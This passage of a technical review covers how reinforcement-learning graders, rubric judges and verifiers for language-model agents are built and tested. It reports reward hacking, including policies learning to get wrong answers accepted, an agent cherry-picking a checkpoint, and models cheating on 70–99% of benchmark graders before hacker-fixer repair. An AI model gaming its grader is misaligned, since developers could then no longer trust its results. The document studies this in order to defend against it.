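A developer could restore the guarantee by turning step scores into potentials, but in ordinary GRPO the scores would then have no effect on groups where every attempt fails. The original reward is the same for all failures, so any total score that differs between them adds a preference that the original reward lacks. Half credit also adds one, because a formula-only answer keeps its value of 0.5 at the end of the attempt instead of being reset to zero.

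Even potential-based shaping guarantees only that the best policy under the original grader stays the best. If a flaw in the grader makes cheating the most rewarding behaviour, cheating will still be the most rewarding after shaping. A poor potential can also slow learning by pointing the policy in the wrong direction for a long time.

Developers who use step scores without the guarantee can limit the risk. They can track the success rate with the original grader and reduce the weight of the step scores once the policy succeeds often enough to learn from final results.

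## A worked case: training an agent to replicate research papers

Falck and colleagues at the AI company Inherent trained an agent called Faraday to replicate research. The company announced it in August 2026. Each task takes up to an hour, and no program can reliably check whether an attempt has succeeded. Faraday's training combines rubrics, a judge and separate credit for each step of an attempt.

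### The task

The agent receives the caption of one results figure and the published paper with that figure removed. It has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200 GPU to redraw the figure by running the experiment behind it, and it must write up what it did. It can use the internet but must not look up the original paper or code based on it. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the agent is told to run the most faithful smaller version that fits within these limits.

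The full collection, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found and removed the figures, and the team checked every task by hand. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. The 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as weather forecasting and materials science.

Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that plans the experiments but is told not to write code. It gives the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the much larger GPT-5.5. To save money, the team used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and a 30-minute limit for the first 382 training steps.

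Training ran for 659 steps, each with eight rollouts on each of ten tasks, for a total of about 52,700 rollouts. That is roughly a hundredth of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but the rollouts would have taken more than four years if they had run one after another and each had used its full time allowance.

### The rubric and the judge

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate rubric for each task. It did not see the original figure, so that the rubric would concentrate on the paper's claim instead of details such as axis ranges. The rubrics cover five dimensions:

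- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and computing budget
- whether the agent followed the rules and did not cheat

One of the figures shows that a language model learning facts about new people quickly gets worse at recalling facts about the people it learned about earlier, and that mixing in the old data only partly prevents this. For the third dimension, the rubric gives 0 to an agent that trains a public language model on unrelated text. An agent that builds the right experiment but merges the results for old and new people into one number gets 0.5. Full marks require tracking the two groups separately, with and without the old data mixed in.

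The judge is Codex running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to examine the original figure, the agent's code and a transcript of everything the agent did, and it can rerun the code. This should make the judge harder to fool than one that reads only the final write-up. The judge scores each dimension from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of these scores.

If the reward were a plain average of the judge's scores, a rollout that scored 0 for integrity and 1 on every other dimension would still get 0.8. The agent is warned in its instructions that fabricated results score zero, but under this formula that would happen only if the judge gave them 0 on every dimension.

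### Averaging three readings

Like a laboratory instrument, the judge can give the same rollout different scores on different readings. From step 491 onwards, Falck and colleagues therefore used the mean of three independent readings. With $m$ readings, the share of the variation within a group that comes from judge noise is

$$\frac{\sigma_n^2/m}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_n^2/m}$$

Here $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise in one reading, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance across rollouts of the average score the judge would give each one over unlimited readings. If the two are equal, noise makes up half of the variance in scores with one reading and a quarter when three readings are averaged.

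The team measured this share on 16 groups of rollouts. It also tested a baseline judge, which used the same model but one fixed prompt for every task. The baseline needed eight readings to be as steady as the rubric judge was with three, so the rubrics cut the number of readings needed by more than half.

### Credit for each turn

The second stabiliser deals with credit assignment. A rollout is a series of turns, and in each turn the model writes a message and usually calls a tool. Late in training, rollouts averaged about 50 turns. The judge also weights each turn by how much it contributed to the result, so that the turns don't all get equal credit.

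The training program then rescales the weights. If turn $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and a raw weight of $u_k$, its final weight is

$$w_k = u_k \cdot \frac{\sum_j n_j}{\sum_j u_j n_j}$$

For example, a rollout might have turns of 100, 300 and 600 tokens with raw weights of 3, 1 and 1. The weighted total is 300 + 300 + 600 = 1,200, but the rollout has only 1,000 tokens, so the program multiplies every weight by 1,000/1,200.

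| Turn | Tokens | Raw weight | Final weight | Share of update with equal credit | Share with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 2.50 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 300 | 1 | 0.83 | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 600 | 1 | 0.83 | 60% | 50% |

If the rollout's advantage is +0.6, each token in the first turn gets +1.5 and each of the others gets +0.5. The total is 100 × 1.5 + 900 × 0.5 = 600, the same as for 1,000 tokens at +0.6. Without the rescaling, the total would have been 720, and a judge that happened to assign large weights would have made the updates larger.

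The weights can't reverse the direction of an update. In a rollout that scores below its group's average, a good turn still becomes less likely, though only slightly if the judge gives it a low weight. The weights also lack the guarantee of potential-based rewards, so a judge that overrates one kind of turn will train the policy to take more turns of that kind. Faraday's judge gave the most credit to turns in the early and middle parts of a rollout, and to turns that handed work to Codex. The important decisions may well happen in those turns. Rerunning some rollouts with a different choice at a heavily weighted turn would test this.

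### Removing parts of the system

When the team continued training from a late checkpoint without the turn weights, the reward collapsed after about 50 steps, whereas it kept rising with them. This is good evidence that the turn weights mattered at that stage, but the first 490 steps had used equal credit and a single judge reading. The ablations did not test the three judge readings separately, so the evidence for using them comes from the noise measurements.

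Another ablation removed Codex and trained the Qwen model to write its own code. This model did worse than Faraday after the same number of steps, even though it had an hour per task when Faraday had only 30 minutes. Its training collapsed after about 300 steps, even though the run used the settings from the end of Faraday's training, which included both stabilisers. The stabilisers therefore do not prevent every collapse.

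The team also tested whether a better prompt could replace training. In each of 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 read Codex's attempts and the judge's comments, then rewrote Codex's instructions. The final instructions were a long list of advice, including a warning against submitting with 40 minutes left, but Codex's score barely improved. This makes it unlikely that Faraday won only because it had learned a simple preference of the judge, such as a format for the write-up. Training could still have taught Faraday judge preferences that are harder to put into words.

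### How well Faraday did

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and with Codex working alone. Each agent made eight attempts per task with the same time and hardware. Faraday had the highest average score on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the held-out science tasks. Three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time. Faraday's average gain on the held-out tasks was a modest 6% over Claude and 8% over Codex.

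The 73% score is weak evidence, because Faraday had trained on those tasks, working through the whole set about 27 times. The 60% score is more informative, since both the papers and the fields were new to Faraday. But the same judge that had supplied Faraday's rewards also scored the test, so Faraday had thousands of hours of practice at scoring well with that judge, and the other two agents had none.

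Some of the attempts show better scientific practice. One figure required training an older type of neural network to produce precisely timed signals, and training failed at first. Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Codex, working alone, steered the network with chosen starting values and then picked a checkpoint that gave the desired result. These examples may not be typical, because the team looked for them where Faraday's lead was largest.

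### Do people agree with the judge?

To test the judge, 19 people with research training ranked six attempts at each of several tasks, giving 76 rankings in all. The team chose ten tasks on which the rubric judge and the baseline judge disagreed strongly, because only disagreements can reveal which judge is closer to people. It measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

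Six attempts form 15 pairs. $C$ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

| Rankings compared | $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the baseline judge | 0.46 | 73% |
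| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 | 60% |
| Baseline judge and people | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric made the judge much more consistent but only slightly increased its agreement with people. When the two judges ordered a pair differently, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, a gap that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.109). In their announcement, Falck and colleagues say the study validates the judge as capturing experts' "research taste", which is more than these numbers support.

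The choice of tasks probably lowered the agreement, because when two judges rank a pair in opposite orders, a person can agree with only one of them. The judge may do better on ordinary tasks, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

People also disagreed with each other, which limits how well any judge could match them. If the judge and the people were measuring the same quality with independent random errors, a rule of thumb from psychological testing would predict agreement of about $\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.30} \approx 0.44$. The actual agreement was 0.19, so the judge was partly measuring something else, unless the choice of tasks explains the whole gap.

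### Why consistency is not correctness

A judge's score can be split into three parts:

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the real quality of the work, $b$ is a lasting bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise that changes with each reading. Averaging several readings reduces only the noise.

Suppose one replication has a quality of 0.6 and another 0.5, but the judge overrates the second by 0.2 because its write-up is tidy. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.15, scoring each replication once ranks the worse one first 68% of the time. Averaging more scores makes the judge more consistent but also more often wrong, because it reduces the noise without reducing the bias. The worse replication ranks first 79% of the time with the mean of three scores, and almost always with the mean of a hundred.

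Rubrics can have the same problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which rubrics written by one model were consistent with each other but differed greatly from those written by other models. A developer who used only one model would not see those differences.

A second human study also supports the judge. In each of 41 rankings, a person compared one attempt by Faraday, one by Claude and one by Codex without knowing which was which. The team used only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both others. People ranked Faraday first in 29 cases and a different agent first in the other 12, whereas random ranking would put Faraday first in about 14. So people usually agree with the judge when it gives Faraday a large lead. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that cases selected this way can't show whether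 people prefer Faraday on average.

### When the published claim is wrong

A grader that rewards results that support a paper's claim works well only if the claim is true. An agent that runs a seemingly sound experiment and gets a different result may have found an error in the paper or made one itself.

An experiment with altered papers shows how hard this is to grade. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two new versions of each of ten papers. One version kept the claim but used a different dataset, and the other changed the claim, usually by reversing it. For example, one paper showed that leaving out a correction step in Adam, a common training algorithm, can make training unstable. The version with the changed claim said that the step is unnecessary.

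The judge preferred Faraday to Codex on 19 of these 20 tasks. Falck and colleagues take this as a weak sign that Faraday can innovate, and caution that nobody validated the judge on such tasks. If the original claim is true, an honest experiment should contradict the reversed one. However, the published example rubrics give credit both for results that support a paper's claim and for honestly reporting results that don't. A high score could therefore go to an agent that found the truth or to one that produced a false result that supports the reversed claim.

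This problem would grow with the collection. The team estimates that three large machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year, and some of the results in those papers would not replicate. So far, the team has mostly avoided such papers by choosing well-known, highly cited ones.

### PaperBench's slower rubrics

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. The researchers wrote the rubrics with help from the papers' own authors, and each one took several weeks to finish. Each rubric breaks a paper into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each requirement in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, or about 400 per paper.

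Before grading, a program runs the submitted code on a fresh machine, which helps separate real results from numbers the agent typed in. The judge then checks whether the code is right, whether it ran, and whether its results match the paper's. A cheaper version of the benchmark skips the run and grades only the code. For OpenAI's o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so the cheaper version is a poor substitute.

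The main judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human verdicts on individual requirements. It cost about $66 per submission, while an expert needed tens of hours. The 0.83 isn't comparable with the 0.19 for Faraday's judge, because the people and the judge in PaperBench applied the same narrow requirements, whereas Inherent's raters ranked whole replications by their own standards. The PaperBench score shows that a model can apply a careful rubric fairly well. It doesn't show whether the rubric describes a good replication, which is why the authors' help was valuable.

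Even so, many small errors can distort the total. If a judge fails 17% of the requirements a submission meets and passes 17% of those it doesn't, a submission that really meets 20% of them will score about 30%, and one that meets 30% will score about 37%. The shared inflation does no harm in GRPO, but the real difference of 10 points has shrunk to 6.6.

### Research questions with no published answer

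An agent replicating a paper starts with a claim to test and most of a method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provided neither. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 for calls to the model. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

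The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU machines, but they chose poor experiments and drew weak conclusions. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

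Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent. PaperBench similarly found in 2025 that most models often stopped early. Preventing o1 from stopping early and telling it to work in small steps raised its score from 13.2% to 24.4%. Replica's rubrics cover the use of time and computing power, so training on them may help with this problem. They offer less practice in abandoning a whole line of research, because the agent has to follow the one in the paper.

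The agents could request reviews of their drafts from other AI systems. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human experts later identified, but it was still too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents usually responded to reviews by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

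Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could speed up progress through reinforcement learning. Their results can't show whether the reviewer they tested is reliable, because both papers it reviewed were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Such a reviewer would also be useless for training, because GRPO learns nothing when every attempt gets the same verdict.

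The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same problems, although that agent used up its budget in about two days and tested its ideas on more realistic data.

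Reviews by the original authors are probably the most trustworthy grades in any of these projects, but they are far too slow for training. At one working day per review, one expert would need about 200 years to grade Faraday's 52,700 rollouts.

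## Can general-purpose models build the graders themselves?

*RLVE* uses 400 hand-written environments, and each PaperBench rubric took people several weeks to write. A language model could do much of this work in minutes. It could write a program that checks answers, write a rubric for a judge to apply, or act as the judge itself. The evidence is best for writing programs, though nearly all of it comes from puzzles, mathematics and code.

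### Programs for tasks the model can't do in its head

A model can often write a program for a task that it can't do reliably by reasoning in words. *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap in a training method called EvoEnv, in which a single model alternates between writing environments and solving problems from them.

Each environment is a Python program that draws a random problem, computes a reference answer, writes the prompt and scores the response. In some environments, the program computes the answer with a known algorithm, such as one for sorting a list. In others, finding an answer is hard even for a computer, but checking one is easy. For example, a program might pick 17, 24 and 38, which sum to 79, and mix them into a list with 5, 12, 29, 41 and 46. The solver has to find numbers in the list that sum to 79. The scorer would also accept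 38 and 41, because it only checks that the numbers are in the list and add up to 79. A list of 40 numbers has about a trillion possible selections, but checking the sum of one takes at most 39 additions.

Before an environment enters training, automatic tests check that its code runs, that it produces varied problems, and that its scorer accepts the reference answer and rejects altered ones. These tests can't show that the code computes what the prompt asks for. An environment that asks for the shortest route but computes the cheapest one could pass them all. GPT-5.4 reviewed 79 environments that had passed and judged 35 of them (44%) faulty.

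EvoEnv therefore has the policy review each environment three times, and rejects it if any review finds a fault. Using GPT-5.4's verdicts as the reference, a single review caught only about a third of the faulty environments, while three reviews caught 88%. By those verdicts, four of the 44 environments that passed all three reviews were still faulty. GPT-5.4 reviewed each environment only once, so its verdicts may contain errors.

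The reviews decide which environments the solver trains on, but they don't affect the reward for writing environments. If they did, the policy could learn to write code that fools its own reviews. The main part of that reward depends on difficulty instead:

$$Q = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat a - 0.3)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the share of up to eight trial problems that the solver gets right, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as $\hat a$ moves away from 30%, where the reward peaks. At that success rate, about 94% of groups of eight attempts are informative. EvoEnv also gives a bonus for novelty and rejects environments on which the solver always or never succeeds. Shi and colleagues suggest that this rejection filter removes the remaining faulty environments, but it would miss an environment that computes the wrong answer to only half of its problems.

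The experiment started with ten hand-written environments and trained three models for 100 steps each. In one run, the model added 840 environments of its own. The table gives average scores on eight tests, mostly in mathematics.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| Problems and answers from the model itself (R-Zero) | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
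| Public mathematics problems (DAPO) | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Hand-made environments (RLVE) | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. The gains are small, and some individual results could be luck. On GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score rose from 65.2% to 70.2%, a difference of about ten questions in a single run. The environments were also narrow, since 68% of those from the audited run involved number theory. Shi and colleagues do not claim that the method would work for open-ended judgement or physical simulation.

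### A stronger model as the author

In EvoEnv, the policy writes its own environments. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) instead used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write them for Qwen2.5-7B. The team gave Claude about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and asked for eight environments per keyword. Claude also judged the environments and revised the ones that failed. The team then dropped any environment whose higher difficulty levels weren't harder. About half, 418, remained. Some of these may still be wrong, because the same model wrote and judged them.

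Training on these environments raised Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%. On a harder version of the benchmark, the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, only slightly above the 13.1% that a model would get by always giving the most common answer to each task.

A further experiment tested whether the code mattered. The team trained copies of Qwen with three kinds of reward, all of which came from Claude:

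| Source of the reward | BIG-Bench Hard | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks the answer | 75.2 | 14.6 |
| A reference answer computed by a program | 74.9 | 14.2 |
| A reference answer reasoned out in words | 68.8 | 14.3 |

Running code produced much better rewards than Claude's reasoning on the first benchmark, but made no real difference on the second. The first benchmark was more likely to show a benefit because the team had taken many of its keywords from that benchmark's tasks.

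### Tests that catch wrong programs

Programming already has automatic graders, but many of them are poor. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of programming problems, are wrong. In another collection, CodeContests, 46% of the passing programs give the right answers but are too slow.

A language model can produce better tests by writing programs that generate them. In one problem, the input is a row of squares with different heights, and the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. A slow solution that starts again from every square still finishes in time on random heights, because most walks are short. But if each of 100,000 squares is lower than the last, it has to take about five billion steps and runs out of time. A model that writes test inputs directly produces rows of 20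 squares or fewer, which the slow solution handles easily. The same model can easily write a short program that prints 100,000 decreasing heights.

HardTestGen generates test inputs in several ways. In the most useful one, the model describes flawed solutions and then produces inputs that would make them fail. The expected outputs come from up to eight solutions written by people, rather than from the model. The method keeps these outputs if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

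He, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *HardTestGen*, a later presentation of the project, that 81.9% of problems ended up with valid tests, at $0.23 per problem. They also took programs written by a small Qwen model and measured what percentage of those that passed each set of tests were correct.

| Tests | All problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 51.6 | 10.8 |
| TACO, an earlier set of model-written tests | 61.0 | 17.8 |
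| HardTestGen, with only directly written inputs | 42.4 | 8.0 |
| HardTestGen, all methods | 79.2 | 55.9 |

Even with the best tests, 44% of the accepted solutions to the hardest problems were wrong. The choice of tests still affected training results. Given ten attempts at each problem in a separate benchmark, Qwen3-4B solved 56.2% of the problems before training, 57.1% after training with TACO's tests and 64.8% after training with HardTestGen's. With one attempt, the scores were 38.5%, 37.0% and 39.4%, so most of the benefit was in solving more problems at least once in ten attempts.

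The same method could work for scientific software when trusted programs already exist. A model could generate unusual inputs for a new climate simulation and compare the simulation's outputs with those of an established one. If nobody has simulated a phenomenon correctly, the model would have no trusted output to compare against.

### Rubrics from papers and expert answers

The model-written rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* worked as well as rubrics written by people, but only when the model had a reference answer. Without one, a model can use other documents. DR Tulu's rubrics drew on web searches, and Replica's drew on the paper the agent had to replicate. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a model extract research goals and matching rubrics from published papers. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans,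 with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Experts approved 84% of the rubrics and preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of the machine-learning goals.

The frozen judge had the same knowledge as the policy at the start of training. The policy was able to improve because the rubrics contained information from the papers that it didn't have when it wrote its plans. But a paper records the approach its authors chose, and a rubric based on it may penalize a different approach that would work as well. An expert's preference for a plan is also weaker evidence than a successful experiment.

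Searching more papers can supply missing facts, but it helps less with anticipating new kinds of bad answer. The rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues studied already dealt mostly with what an answer should include, and a model asked for a longer rubric might only list more facts.

### Models as judges of their own work

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn from its own grading without reference answers. The first experiment used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. Qwen2.5-7B played the game, and a frozen copy of the model graded its answers.

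The team tried four versions of the judge's instructions. With three of them, the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its real performance suffered. Training with the fourth and most explicit version worked about as well as training with an exact checker. Both improved on the untrained model by around 20%.

This success is harder to repeat where no exact checker exists. The researchers had a program that marked Countdown answers correctly, so they could see which instructions had failed. For open scientific questions, all four versions might have produced a rising reward, and the team would have had no easy way to choose between them.

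They then moved to integrals and had the model generate practice problems as well as solve and judge them. Its score on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, reached 43% and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues describe this as an 8% improvement on the base model, and think the frozen judge probably caused the plateau. They also say the model surpassed GPT-4o, which scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point gap is very weak evidence that it is better.

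A judge can also help train a policy that solves problems better than the judge does. GPT-4o judged a version of Qwen that already scored 50% on the exam, and training raised Qwen's score to 67%. Checking an integral is much easier than finding one, because the judge only has to differentiate the answer and compare the result with the original function. GPT-4o was also harder to fool than the small Qwen judge, but Simonds and colleagues leave open whether judges will improve faster than the policies learning to exploit them.

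Developers can train better judges by planting errors in correct work. A developer who changes a sign in a valid proof knows where the mistake is, and can reward a judge for finding it without asking an expert to mark anything. However, planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A judge could become good at spotting changed signs and still accept a proof that relies on a false but plausible lemma.

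### Automatic repair

A model can also look for flaws in an existing grader and fix them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to cheat on 1,968 computing tasks and found that 16% could be passed without doing the work. Members of the same group later put the figure at 22% of 1,860 tasks. The team then set up a loop with three roles. A "hacker" looks for a way to cheat, a "fixer" changes the grader to block it, and a "solver" does the task honestly to check that correct work still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

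The solver is essential because without it, the fixer could prevent cheating by making the grader reject everything. In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues saved money by testing repairs against a single reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate programming technique that this solution didn't use.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended the loop and tested whether a weaker model could protect graders from a stronger one. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired the graders for 102 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 then tried to cheat.

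| Claude Opus 5's results | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating attempts that succeeded | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Cheating attempts that succeeded when it could read the grader's code | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 91.2% |

The repairs were effective but far from complete. Without the checks on honest work, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. Luna's access to the grader's code also mattered. When Luna looked for flaws without seeing the code, Claude's success rate with access to the code stayed at 91.2%.

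Zeng and colleagues told the models to cheat, so these percentages don't show how often a policy would cheat in ordinary training. They also did not test the repaired graders in reinforcement learning, leaving that to future work. The method suits flaws in software, where the fixer can run the new grader and see whether the trick still works. A chemistry grader that overrates an unstable molecule would be harder to repair, because the fixer would first need to know that the molecule is unstable.

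### Changing the practice problems

A model can redesign part of its training without changing the grader. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, trained Qwen3-4B to guide several characters across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. After each round, the model read a summary of its failures and changed the settings of the program that generated the puzzles. It could choose how many puzzles to practise at each grid size, how many holes they had, and how often a character had to wait for another.

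When the model in training chose the puzzle settings, it learned to find valid routes 51.7% of the time on puzzles with three characters, compared with 45.2% when the untrained base model chose them. The model in training picked few of the largest grids, which it usually failed, and more of the medium-sized ones, which it could sometimes solve. This is a more flexible version of the adaptive difficulty in *RLVE*.

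The model had no access to the reward function or the test puzzles. If it could have changed the reward function, the easiest way to raise its score would have been to make the grader more lenient. The study therefore supports letting models choose what to practise, but it isn't evidence that they can safely set their own grading standards.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and a copy of it judges the answers. On 80 questions, the judge makes random errors, accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 10% of right ones. The gap $J$ between the average rewards for right and wrong answers is 0.8. On the other 20, both copies hold the same false belief, so the judge accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. There $J = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. The average is

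$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.44$$

The average is well above zero, so training would appear to be working. The policy would improve on the 80 questions but become more likely to repeat its mistakes on the other 20. Taking the majority of three independent readings would raise $J$ to about 0.94 on the 80 questions but leave it at −1 on the 20. A judge from another company would help only if it hadn't learned the same error, and both models might have learned it from the same papers.

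There seem to be three ways for a model to build a grader that is more reliable than its own answers. The grader can run a computation that the model can't do reliably in words, use evidence the model didn't have, or rely on an experiment.

Most of the successes fit this account. EvoEnv and ReSyn used computation, HardTestGen combined computation with human-written programs, and Goel and colleagues took evidence from papers. R-Zero, which relied on the model's own answers, lowered the average score of each of the three models in the EvoEnv comparison. This result is suggestive, but the methods also differed in other ways.

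Self-judging looks like an exception because the judge in the integral experiments had no tools, references or measurements, but its calculation was easier than the solver's. It could differentiate a proposed answer even when it couldn't have found that answer itself. Random errors also do less harm than errors shared across reviews, which may be why EvoEnv's repeated reviews worked so well. If the model had missed faults in one review because it had learned something false, two more reviews by the same model would have missed most of them too.

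A model can improve on its own answers without outside help if checking is easier than solving and its errors are mostly random. For many scientific questions, checking is no easier than solving. To judge whether a compound blocks a particular receptor, for example, a model without data has to recall or guess the same fact it needed to answer the question.

Writing a grader as code doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. A model can write an excellent program for counting the atoms in a molecule because the answer follows from the definition of a chemical formula. If it writes a program to predict toxicity from memory, the program will be fast and consistent, but it will repeat any errors in what the model learned about toxicity. Correcting those errors requires toxicity data or a laboratory test.

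A model could still do much of the work around an experiment, such as writing the protocol, programming the equipment and turning the readings into a score, while the measurement would supply the knowledge the model lacks. But the model could still distort the grade by choosing the wrong control sample or misreading an image, as GPT-6 Astra did when counting bacterial colonies.

### Can any reward be complete?

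The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that no specified reward is complete. A written reward covers only the conditions its author thought of, so a policy may find an output that meets them all but is still bad. Examples include molecules with the right formula but an absurd structure, and long medical answers that satisfy a rubric. Having a model write the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the model has to anticipate the same failures.

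This objection is weak for some tasks. A few lines of code can fully specify "Find numbers in this list that sum to 79," and an answer that passes the check has no hidden fault. The reward is incomplete only when the developer wants something broader, such as a model that reasons well about science. Nobody can write that goal as a short program, so developers train models on many narrow tasks and hope the skills carry over.

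An incomplete reward can also be useful. It only has to rank the outputs the policy produces, and developers can repair it as those outputs change. DR Tulu's changing rubrics and the hacker-fixer loop both work this way. The repaired graders in Zeng and colleagues' experiments still had flaws, but those flaws would have been harder for a policy to find.

This reply depends on someone noticing the failure. The hacker-fixer loop can detect cheating on a computing task because a judge can inspect the commands and see that the work wasn't done. If a policy proposes a false but convincing explanation of a disease, a hacker, fixer and judge that share the false belief would leave the grader unchanged. Moya and colleagues' result applies here too, since no one can tell from training logs alone that accepted answers are wrong. For model-written graders in science, the sample of accepted answers still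 has to be checked by experts or in the laboratory.
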